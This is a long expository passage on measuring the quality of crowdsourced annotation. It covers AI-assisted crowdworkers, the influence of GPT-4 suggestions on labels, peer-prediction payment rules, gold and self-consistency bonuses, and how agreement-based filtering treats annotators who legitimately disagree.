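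AI use is particularly hard to detect in labels, because a label such as "harmful" has no writing style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report that among 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in crowdsourced text, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53 percent of AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not cover. They recommend tracking workers across many studies, since a small group accounts for most of the AI use.

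Automated respondents can also pass attention checks, but *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* points out that this doesn't show how common they are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but in about 16 percent of 400 responses from another company. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Researchers interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* were more worried about careless people, whom attention checks can still catch.

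Even rare AI use matters if it affects the items where a client most needs an independent opinion. Suppose Ben starts to doubt himself, asks a chatbot about the three coded comments and accepts its answers. If the chatbot also misreads the code, his agreement with the majority rises from 7 items out of 10 to all 10, while his accuracy falls from 10 to 7. His attention checks and approval history would not show the change.

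### When clients supply AI suggestions

Many clients now show annotators an AI model's answer and ask them to confirm or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of this practice on 410 annotators. In the main part of the study, groups of five annotators labelled 200 quotes from conversations about Covid-19 in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Only some annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions.

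| Result | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score when the majority labels served as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so its score rose only because the people who created the answer key had seen its answers. The suggestions also changed how often people in the conversations appeared to base vaccine decisions on data. Annotators found four such quotes without suggestions and 19 with them.

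The usual warning signs did not appear. Annotators with suggestions took longer per quote, though this may be because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed about as many basic understanding checks as annotators without suggestions, and most groups reported understanding the task better. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements, but there was no independent answer key to check them against. Agreement was no longer evidence that they were improvements, because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions.

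The experiment by Beck and colleagues did have an answer key. The researchers planted errors in greenhouse gas figures and told annotators that the figures came from an AI. Annotators caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. If five annotators each independently missed such an error 69 percent of the time, a majority would accept the wrong figure 82 percent of the time. Annotators with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones, so a score based on agreement could favour people who trusted the AI too much.

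Suggestions can still save time without reducing accuracy. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) compared annotators who marked the grammatical structure of sentences from scratch with annotators who corrected a program's output. Those correcting the output worked faster and agreed more with each other, and were about as accurate against gold labels. The client can measure how much suggestions influence annotators by having some people label a sample of the same items without suggestions.

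## What annotators do when matching is rewarded

Once pay or further work depends on matching, annotators have a reason to change their labels, which the comparisons of agreement with accuracy so far took as given. Someone who wants the money should enter the label that others are most likely to enter, even while believing it is wrong. Carla, who knows the code but enters what she expects others to enter, is responding sensibly to that incentive.

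This problem can arise without codes or unusual expertise. Suppose half of a set of comments contain a subtle threat. Annotators notice it in 40 percent of those comments and wrongly see one in 10 percent of the others. (The percentages come from a test case in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes.) An annotator who sees a threat is right 80 percent of the time, but a second annotator who labels the same comment honestly will mark it as harmful only 34 percent of the time. If the client pays for each match, the first annotator will be paid almost twice as often for answering "not harmful" as for answering "harmful", which is probably correct.

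Paying annotators simply for matching each other therefore rewards honesty only if, when one annotator sees a comment as harmful, the other will most likely label it "harmful", and the same holds for "not harmful".

### Peer prediction

Researchers have tried to design better payments for cases where nobody can check the answers. In peer prediction, an annotator's pay still depends on other people's reports, but the designer sets the amounts so that honesty pays best for anyone who expects the others to be honest. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning no one can gain by being the only one to change.

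Rewarding matches also allows other equilibria. If everyone else marks every comment as harmless, an annotator usually does best to do the same, and nobody needs to read the comments. Designers can make particular equilibria of this kind less profitable, but they generally can't remove them all, because payment depends only on how reports compare with one another.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on which equilibrium people choose. They told Mechanical Turk workers a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20 percent of the sweets in a type A house and 70 percent in a type B house, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to what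 all the children claim. The house represents the true label, and the sweet represents an annotator's private impression of the item.

In the first version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. Each player's payment depended on how their claim compared with that of one other player, chosen at random.

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
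| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's can expect about $0.92 for telling the truth and $0.67 for lying. A player with gummy bears can expect $0.90 for the truth and $0.57 for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays $0.91 a round on average. But if all three players always claim M&M's, they get $1.50 each.

Many players worked this out, although they couldn't talk to each other and saw only a summary of the others' past claims. The share of games in which everyone was always claiming M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. About 5 percent of games ended with everyone telling the truth. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to always claiming them during the game.

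The researchers then tried three more payment rules, designing each in the light of earlier results.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | About 46%, all M&M's | About 5% |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | 36%, all gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players; if all agree, each can gain by switching | Under 5%, with one player differing from the rest | None |
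| Four players; $0.15 each if all agree, about $0.50 if all are honest | Under 2%, all M&M's | None |

Equal payments didn't prevent coordination, because gummy bears were slightly more common and so became the obvious choice. In the exit survey, players said they chose them for this reason. The last two rules stopped players from all making the same claim, but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to random guessing, possibly because the payments were too complicated to work out.

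In a final version, players received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them told the truth throughout the game, compared with about 15 percent under the first rule, 20 percent under the third and 16 percent under the fourth.

In all, 1,988 people played 861 games. The analysis excludes 37 games in which a player lost connection. The evidence that people coordinate on uninformative answers is convincing for this game. The comparison with constant pay is weaker, because the players who received constant pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. The versions ran one after another, so differences between them could partly reflect who was available at the time.

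The game also differs from annotation in how much effort an honest answer takes. Players only had to look at their sweet, while annotators may have to read a long comment, and constant pay gives them no reason to make that effort. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when honest answers take effort. But the effort would also make it more tempting to give the same answer every time without reading.

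The instructions also presented false claims as acceptable, and players stayed with the same partners. Crowdworkers who never see each other's labels would find it harder to coordinate, though a team in the same office could do so easily.

### Where peer-based pay has worked

Shnayder and colleagues describe a more favourable experiment by Faltings and others, also from 2014, in which simple payments based on other people's answers encouraged effort, and workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. This is possibly because the task had many possible answers, so there was no obvious one to settle on. Annotators would find coordination much easier if they could choose only between "harmful" and "not harmful".

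Several studies have used the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for giving surprisingly popular answers. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices with the truth serum than in a control group. The higher admission rate is probably more honest, because few people would falsely confess, but the survey had no way to check individual answers.

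*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a task closer to annotation, comparing social and financial incentives for online workers doing content analysis. Workers were more accurate when the incentives combined money with a request to think about how their peers would answer, while most of the other schemes had little effect. This supports peer-based rewards, since the experiment measured accuracy and not just agreement. Thinking about other people's answers may make workers read more carefully, and when most people can find the correct answer, predicting their answers is a good way to find it.

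*Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) describes an experiment in India in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help decide who received cash prizes. When they were not paid for accuracy, they lied in favour of family and friends. Paying them based on other farmers' reports improved accuracy about as much as paying them based on later verification. In a related study of small business owners in India, Rigol, Hussam and Roth found that peer prediction fully corrected the misreporting caused by high stakes.

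These results can be consistent with the Halloween experiment. A farmer who exaggerates a cousin's ability will usually disagree with neighbours who have different cousins to favour, so he earns less by lying when agreement is paid. Paying for agreement therefore discourages biases that differ from person to person, but on the coded comments most annotators make the same mistake, and the payment would reward them for it. Annotators also rarely care who benefits from a label, so their main temptation is to save effort.

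In a review of such payment methods, Lehmann (2024) concludes that the evidence for their effect on truth-telling is limited and generally weak. Most of the methods are difficult to test because they are too complex to explain easily to participants, and Lehmann recommends simpler ones.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a way to make fixed answers unprofitable in 2013. Two annotators label several comments, at least one of which they share. For a shared comment, each receives

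payment = match − Σ_k h_1k h_2k

where match is 1 if their labels agree and 0 if they don't, and h_1k and h_2k are the shares of comments to which the first and second annotators give label k. The sum is how often their labels would agree if someone paired them at random, without regard to which comment each label belonged to. On average, the payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement.

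In the constructed example below, both annotators mark a fifth of comments as harmful, except in the second row.

| What both annotators do | Match on the same comment | Match on unrelated comments | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read honestly | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Always enter "not harmful" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mark comments as harmful at random | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Mark every comment with a swear word as harmful | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

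The payment removes the reward for always giving the same answer, because annotators who do so agree just as often on unrelated comments. It also removes the reward for guessing. When there are two labels and annotators' honest impressions tend to agree, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays annotators at least as much when everyone is honest as it does under any other combination of strategies. The only other combination that pays the same is everyone swapping the two labels.

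Tasks with more labels need a further change. Suppose annotators rate abuse as none, moderate or severe. Someone who sees moderate abuse can expect a colleague to choose "severe" more often than usual, so near-misses carry information that simple matching ignores. Shnayder and others' correlated agreement rule therefore pays for every pair of labels that occurs together more often than chance, and subtracts the rate at which such pairs occur on unrelated items. Its guarantee is weaker, because honest annotators earn at least as much as they would with any other strategy, but are certain to earn more only than with strategies that ignore the items. To use the rule, a client needs to know which labels tend to occur together, but not how often.

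A third approach, by Radanovic and Faltings, pays an annotator the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the share of a comment's other annotators who chose the same label, divided by that label's share across all comments. If 60 percent of the others chose "harmful" for a comment but only 20 percent of all labels are "harmful", the payment for choosing it is log 3. If everyone labels every comment "not harmful", the ratio is 1 and the payment is zero. This method works well only when many people label each comment, which is expensive.

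Shnayder and colleagues tested these rules in simulations, some with error patterns estimated from students grading one another in large online courses. The simulated participants gradually switched to whichever strategy paid best. When payments were based on a single item, everyone could end up giving the same answer even if more than half had started out honest. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and two labels, honest reporting prevailed from every starting mixture they considered.

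That is a clear improvement over the earlier rules, but the simulated annotators could only be honest or always give the same answer. The guarantees likewise assume that each annotator gets a single impression of each comment. In real comments, annotators can find easier things to agree on, such as swear words. In the last row of the table, annotators who skim for swear words earn almost 50 percent more than those who read honestly, because their answers match perfectly but still vary from comment to comment.

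The rule can also pay a correct minority less than it would earn by copying the majority. Suppose that six of the ten comments in the first example are harmful: three of the seven plain ones and all three coded ones. Ana marks only the three plain ones as harmful, and Ben marks all six. They match on seven comments, and their expected agreement on unrelated comments is 46 percent, so Ben earns 0.24 per comment on average. If he copied the ordinary reading, as Carla does, he would match Ana on everything and earn 1 − 0.58, or 0.42, so he loses more than 40 percent of that possible bonus by marking the coded comments correctly.

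### Paying by gold questions

Bonuses can instead depend on gold items. If the gold labels are correct, this doesn't reward annotators for guessing what colleagues will say, but a fixed pass mark gives them a reason to do only enough to pass. In a model from Liu and colleagues' study of golden questions, annotators choose how much effort to make, knowing that they will receive a bonus if they pass the test. As the test gets longer and more precise, they can safely reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark.

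Suppose annotators earn a bonus for scoring at least 90 percent on a test of 200 gold items. Someone with a true accuracy of 93 percent will pass about 96 percent of the time. Raising their accuracy to 97 percent would take more work and increase their chance of a bonus by only about four percentage points. A higher pass mark would encourage more effort but also deny the bonus to more people who had worked carefully.

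This response also makes longer tests less useful than ordinary statistics suggests. If annotators' effort were fixed and safely above the pass mark, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the client added gold items. When annotators adjust their effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of gold items. Going from 20 to 200 items would reduce it roughly fourfold.

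*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. It measures the value a client loses because the client can't observe an annotator's effort directly. With a single bonus, this loss shrinks at the slow rate above. With steadily rising pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so checking ten times as many items would cut it tenfold. No other kind of contract shrinks it at a faster rate. This is a good theoretical argument for paying a little for each correct gold answer instead of a lump sum at a cut-off. Both results assume that annotators understand the payment rule and choose their effort accordingly, which real annotators may do only roughly.

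In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, Liu and colleagues tested how well golden questions identify careful annotators. The experiment doesn't show that the prospect of a bonus made anyone more careful.

### Paying by self-consistency

Gold questions are less suitable when annotators choose the better of two AI answers and reasonable people differ. An expert's choice is then a poor test of whether an annotator was trying. *How Humans Help LLMs* models each annotator as paying full attention to a share η of items and flipping a coin on the rest. If an attentive annotator prefers the first answer with probability p and the expert does so with probability q, their chance of agreeing is

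1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q are both 70 percent, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. The client would need to check many items to tell them apart. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the client would have to check 100 to 500 items to make the combined risk of error reasonably low, even under very favourable assumptions. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to repeat a large share of the work.

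They propose showing annotators some of the same pairs twice and rewarding consistency. The chance of the same choice both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how often attentive people are unsure enough to choose at random. If δ is 0.2, a fully attentive annotator is consistent 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin-flipper. The gap is 40 points instead of eight, and nobody loses money for having unusual preferences. A client could apply this to comments as well, and Ben would do well because he recognises the code every time.

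The large advantage depends on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Paying for consistency would encourage annotators to take shortcuts like this, or to repeat answers they remember instead of judging the pair again. Ana would also receive a full bonus if she misread the code the same way twice. Self-consistency is therefore a promising way to detect random answers on subjective tasks, but it would be risky to base pay on it alone.

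### Pressure to agree at work

Schools and exam boards have long dealt with a similar problem. Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, describes a common system in which two raters mark each piece of work and a third steps in if their marks differ by more than one point. Raters who disagree too often may lose their place on the panel, so they have a reason to avoid extreme marks. On a scale from 1 to 6, a rater who gives a 4 is safe if the other gives a 3, 4 or 5. A rater who gives a 6 is safe only if the other gives a 5 or 6. A rater who thinks an essay is outstanding, but isn't sure the other will agree, is therefore safer giving it a lower mark.

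High agreement within pairs of raters can also hide unfairness between pairs. Two strict raters may agree perfectly with each other, and so may two lenient ones, but candidates marked by the strict pair will get lower marks for the same work.

Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, argues that pressure to agree reduces validity because a second rating is useful only if it adds independent information. If the second rater predicts the first rater's mark, the two marks contain little more information than one. Linacre illustrates this with invented marks from ten raters for seven pieces of work, in which no two raters differ by more than a point on any piece. Statistical analysis makes these marks look extraordinarily precise, much as it does for some real exams that force agreement. The example shows how forced agreement can create the appearance of precision, but it doesn't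 measure how often raters change their marks to fit in.

Fieldwork in annotation centres shows the pressure more directly, though it can't measure the effect on accuracy either. For *Making Data Work Count* (2024), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues spent 160 hours observing two centres in India, where senior annotators checked the work of newer ones. Clients largely decided what the centres counted, and the researchers argue that this left little room for annotators' own judgement.

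At the Chinese centres that Zhang and colleagues studied, some clients required 98 or 99 percent accuracy. A reviewer, then a quality inspector and finally the client's own inspectors checked the labels, and any of them could send the work back. Under such a system, an annotator who disagrees with the expected reading has to persuade several people or redo the work. Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy in these workplaces as performative, because workers have to make ambiguous material fit the client's standard of precision. They connect this extra work with harm to workers' health and finances.

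Strict targets can also be reasonable. A client training a system to detect pedestrians has good reason to demand very few errors, and several rounds of review will catch many careless mistakes. Strict targets are most likely to distort labels when the instructions are unclear or the reviewers share a misconception.

The label to match may also come from a machine. Some clients tested finished work with algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues found that machine outputs, which people treated as a possible source of the correct answer, often influenced workers' decisions. An annotator in Ben's position would then have reason to enter the label he expects the client's model to give, even on the comments where the model most needs correcting.

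## Tasks with more than one defensible answer

The coded comments had correct labels, even though most annotators missed them. Other items have no single correct label, because competent people can differ over whether a joke about religion is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements about chatbot answers from each of two datasets. Many were about taste, such as how long an answer should be or how to lay it out, while others were about whether the chatbot should have refused the request.

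When an item has more than one defensible answer, a match score measures how closely an annotator agrees with the people who set the gold label or formed the majority. In a constructed example, 100 careful annotators choose between pairs of AI answers that differ only in length. Eighty prefer short answers and 20 prefer long ones, and each follows their preference 90 percent of the time.

| Annotator (constructed) | Average match with the others |
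|---|---|
| Careful, prefers short answers | 69% |
| Careful, prefers long answers | 30% |
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Always picks the shorter answer without reading | 74% |

Someone who reads nothing gets the highest score. The annotators who prefer long answers score lower than someone who flips a coin, even though they are as careful as the rest.

Some projects ask for personal preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 annotators in five countries to give their own opinions instead of following a rubric. Scoring them by agreement would penalise some of them for following that instruction.

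### Shared and individual truths

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that allows for both kinds of task. The model separates five influences on a label. These overlap with the five sources of annotation problems described earlier, but the aim here is to estimate the size of each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Influence | Symbol | Example |
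|---|---|---|
| Shared truth | μ_j | Most people would call comment j offensive |
| The annotator's own stable interpretation | δ_ij | Annotator i finds jokes about religion offensive and would say so every time |
| Item difficulty | β_j | Without the rest of the thread, nobody can tell whether the comment is sarcastic |
| Annotator tendency | ρ_i | Annotator i considers sarcasm offensive but often fails to notice it |
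| Passing noise | σ_ijt | Annotator i slips at the end of a long shift |

If a task has one shared truth, every annotator is trying to report μ_j. If it has individual truths, annotator i is trying to report

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

and the other three influences can still lead them astray. An annotator can therefore be wrong by their own standard.

A manager mainly needs to distinguish δ from ρ. An annotator who keeps missing sarcasm needs training, while one who takes a stricter view of religious jokes may not. Both differ from their colleagues in a consistent way, so the manager can't use an agreement score to tell them apart. Chew and colleagues address this by having annotators review their own labels later. On rereading, the annotator who missed the sarcasm should notice it and reject the original label, while the stricter annotator should stand by theirs.

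### A test with four annotators

Chew and colleagues tried this out on a dataset from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a constructed example, the first statement is "A man carries a guitar case onto a bus" and the second is "A musician is travelling". One reader may think the second follows, while another points out that the man could be carrying the case for a friend.

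Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. Two months later, all four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues then defined errors in two ways. A label was an error against consensus if it differed from the label with the most favourable judgments, and an error against individual truth if the annotator later rejected their own explanation. The table shows how much the tendency to make errors varied, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale that such models use.

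| Definition of an error | Variation between items | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the consensus label | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Rejected by the annotator who gave it | 0.05 | 1.19 |

By the first definition, a typical label had an 18 percent chance of being an error. The chance rose to 32 percent for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23 percent for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. By the second definition, a typical label had a 7 percent chance of being an error. The item made almost no difference, but an annotator one standard deviation above average would reject 21 percent of their own labels, while one the same distance below would reject 2 percent.

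A third analysis covered all four annotators' judgments of their own and one another's work. The chance that a judge accepted a label varied most between judges (1.08) and between items (0.97), less between particular pairs of labeller and judge (0.48), and very little between labellers (0.13).

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared truth, but the evidence for that is weak. In the second analysis, annotators judged their own labels, so the large variation between them could come from either labelling or judging. The third analysis separates the two roles, and nearly all the variation is between judges. The figure of 1.19 therefore probably reflects how strictly people reviewed their own work more than how they interpreted the statements. Someone who approved all their own explanations would have no errors by this definition, even if they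 had labelled carelessly.

The third analysis doesn't meet the researchers' own standard either. They say that individual truths should produce much more variation between labellers, and between labeller–judge pairs, than between items. The variances (squared standard deviations) are 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The variation between pairs is the best sign that some annotators shared an interpretation. But in four of the 16 pairs, annotators are judging themselves, so some of that variation may only reflect people being kinder to their own explanations. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

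Four people are also too few to show how much annotators differ in general. Even if the researchers knew each person's tendency exactly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among the four would be compatible with a population standard deviation anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.4, assuming a normal distribution.

The study found that ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error measured against consensus, but its definition of ambiguity almost guaranteed a strong association. An item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and they could only accept labels that someone had chosen. Every ambiguous item therefore had at least one label that differed from the consensus. Chew and colleagues describe the measure as a diagnostic and don't claim that ambiguity causes errors.

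The test couldn't measure passing noise properly because that requires people to label the same item more than once, and the two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of coding a single label as right or wrong. The model is still a useful list of what a client would need to separate, but a convincing test would require many more annotators and repeated labels.

### When annotators can choose only one answer

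Many tasks hide legitimate disagreement by making annotators choose a single label even when they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects rankings of AI judges. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it matches a single human label for each item, such as the majority label. The paper compares this with an approach in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

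Single choices provably can't, in general, show which answers raters would have accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake. If half the raters call a comment toxic, every rater may be certain of their label, or every rater may think either label would do. The AI judge that best matches single choices can therefore be among the worst when raters may give several answers.

The researchers' case study used online comments people had already rated for toxicity, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" combined into one answer. They varied the chance that someone who gave this answer would also have accepted "toxic". They then calculated how often each of five AI judges would agree with the human raters on whether to allow or suppress a comment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the single human labels best throughout.

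| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Same decision as people: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Same decision as people: Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

At 30 percent, the judge with the best match rate performs about a third worse than the best available judge. Nobody asked the original raters which answers they would have accepted, so this case study shows only that the ranking could reverse. The final version of the research, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers a broader set of 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. In those experiments, the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by allowing several ratings.

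These experiments tested AI judges, not human annotators, so they don't show how often annotators' rankings would reverse. But the same reasoning applies to annotators, because a match score treats a person's single choices the same way as a model's. In a hypothetical example, a client has ten gold comments. Six are clear. For the other four, both "offensive" and "not offensive" are reasonable, but the client's expert had to choose one label and chose "not offensive" for all four.

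| Annotator (constructed) | Matches with the single gold label | Reasonable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kofi: right on all six clear comments, chooses "offensive" on the other four | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lena: wrong on two clear comments, chooses "not offensive" on the other four | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Kofi ranks below Lena only because he and the expert labeled the open cases differently. Accepting both labels corrects the order, but then nobody can fail on those four comments. Only six of the ten comments still test the annotators, so the client would need a longer test to get an equally precise score.

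Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark several answers or adding an option such as "maybe" for cases where both answers are reasonable. Projects can also ask more specific questions. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project that gave each text three labels: whether it contained offensive words, whether it was offensive under a more lenient reading, and how it might come across if a member of the group it mentions had said it. Two annotators who disagree about whether a text is "toxic" may give the same answers to all three questions, but the extra labels did not always increase agreement.

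### Telling errors from perspectives

Accepting several answers can also hide poor work. If annotators can defend any label as their perspective, a client has no grounds for correcting Dev, who skims, or Ana, who doesn't know the code. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that much disagreement comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which researchers should fix, and that tasks range from objective to subjective. For objective tasks, accepting a wrong label as a perspective makes the data worse.

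Choosing the better of two AI answers is a relatively subjective task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that annotators may differ in how they weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone. But an annotator can also misread an answer or click on the wrong one, so a client still has to tell mistakes from differences in taste.

One way to tell errors from legitimate variation is to look at annotators' reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and legitimate variation as different labels given for valid reasons. Their dataset includes explanations and later reviews so that the two can be separated. They also tested whether software could find the errors, and GPT-4 did best but was worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate the explanations as well as check them, which would save a lot of human work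 if the models' judgments are sound.

Reviewing annotators' reasons should catch Dev's mistakes, because he would notice them on a second reading. It may not catch Ana's, because she would reread the coded comments and still find them harmless. Her explanation would make sense to anyone who doesn't know the code, so the method depends on a reviewer with the relevant knowledge.

Discussion can bring out that knowledge. In a study that Thomas and colleagues describe, two experts labelled whether texts were factually consistent, then discussed every case they disagreed on. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Because the task was factual, this suggests most of the original disagreements were oversights or misunderstandings. On a question of taste, the same rise might only mean that one person had given in.

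Other methods look for patterns in who disagrees. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE, a model that assumes each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gives it deliberately. NUTMEG allows a separate true label for each group of annotators, such as women and men. It assumes that an annotator gives their group's label with probability θ and otherwise answers out of habit or at random. It therefore treats disagreement between groups as a difference in perspective, but counts scattered disagreement against the annotator.

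Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, who labelled 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG's estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because it followed NUTMEG's own assumptions. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's views with 92 percent accuracy when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10 percent.

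On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels were better at predicting how different groups would rate politeness, but not significantly better at predicting how they would rate offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people's views of offensiveness in that dataset did not vary systematically by group.

A client also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids this by grouping annotators according to how much they agree with one another. But people can agree because they share a mistake. If annotators who don't know the code form one group and those who do form another, either method could present "not harmful" as the first group's legitimate view. A stable group is evidence that a disagreement is systematic, but someone still has to judge whether the groups differ in values or in knowledge.

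### Whose views remain after filtering

Despite these difficulties, many teams remove the annotators who agree least with the others. Suppose the client with 100 annotators removes the ten lowest scorers. On a long enough test, all ten will be people who prefer long answers. The share of choices in favour of long answers falls from 26 to 19 percent, and a model trained on the data will underestimate how popular long answers are. If the client removes 20 people, the share falls to 10 percent, and the only remaining votes for long answers come from people who usually prefer short ones.

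Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two real datasets in which earlier researchers had used evidence such as attention checks to identify spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about their experiences. Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators by MACE, by CrowdTruth's quality score and by average kappa with the others, then removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked.

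The filters worked best when they removed few annotators. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only while they removed less than 10 percent of annotators. Their accuracy peaked when they removed 2 to 4 percent. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once filters removed more than about 5 percent, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine annotators. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers most, although its designers meant it to allow for ambiguous items.

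The filters did badly because they tested for the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers spread their answers much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who answered at random, all three methods detected them fairly well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets, because those spammers agreed with other people quite often. MACE detected all of them in the harmful-language data but failed on the survey.

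The 5 percent limit may not apply elsewhere, because only two of the 22 datasets the researchers considered had the information they needed. Some annotators may also have been misclassified as spammers. But the results support checking for carelessness with evidence that doesn't depend on taste, such as questions with near-certain answers, before removing annotators based on agreement.

Filtering does not always affect one group more than others. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applied the same CrowdTruth cut-off to two datasets. In one, the cut-off removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democratic-leaning and two independent-leaning. In the other, it removed eight or nine from each group. The first result may reflect political bias, but the counts alone can't establish that because they don't account for how many people from each group took part or how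 carefully they worked. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found no significant difference between liberals, moderates and conservatives, or between men and women, in how well they agreed with the combined labels.

Teams can raise agreement scores by removing annotators or labels that diverge, or by writing clearer instructions that settle real confusion. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that high scores require removal, but removing people is often quicker than rewriting instructions.

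Discarding disagreement can also affect how a trained model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 points on the study's scale, averaging them by 0.229, using the majority vote by 0.158, and requiring full consensus by 0.039. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the benefit may come from preserving how strongly people leaned one way, which a majority vote discards. The researchers varied how they combined ratings, not which annotators they kept, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about filtering annotators.

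A model may still represent dissenting annotators poorly even when their labels are kept in the data. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models that predict each annotator's labels separately were more accurate for annotators who agreed more with others. Having more labels from a person made no significant difference, so a client can't expect to fix this just by asking people with unusual views to label more items.

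## Whether labels and scores can be reproduced

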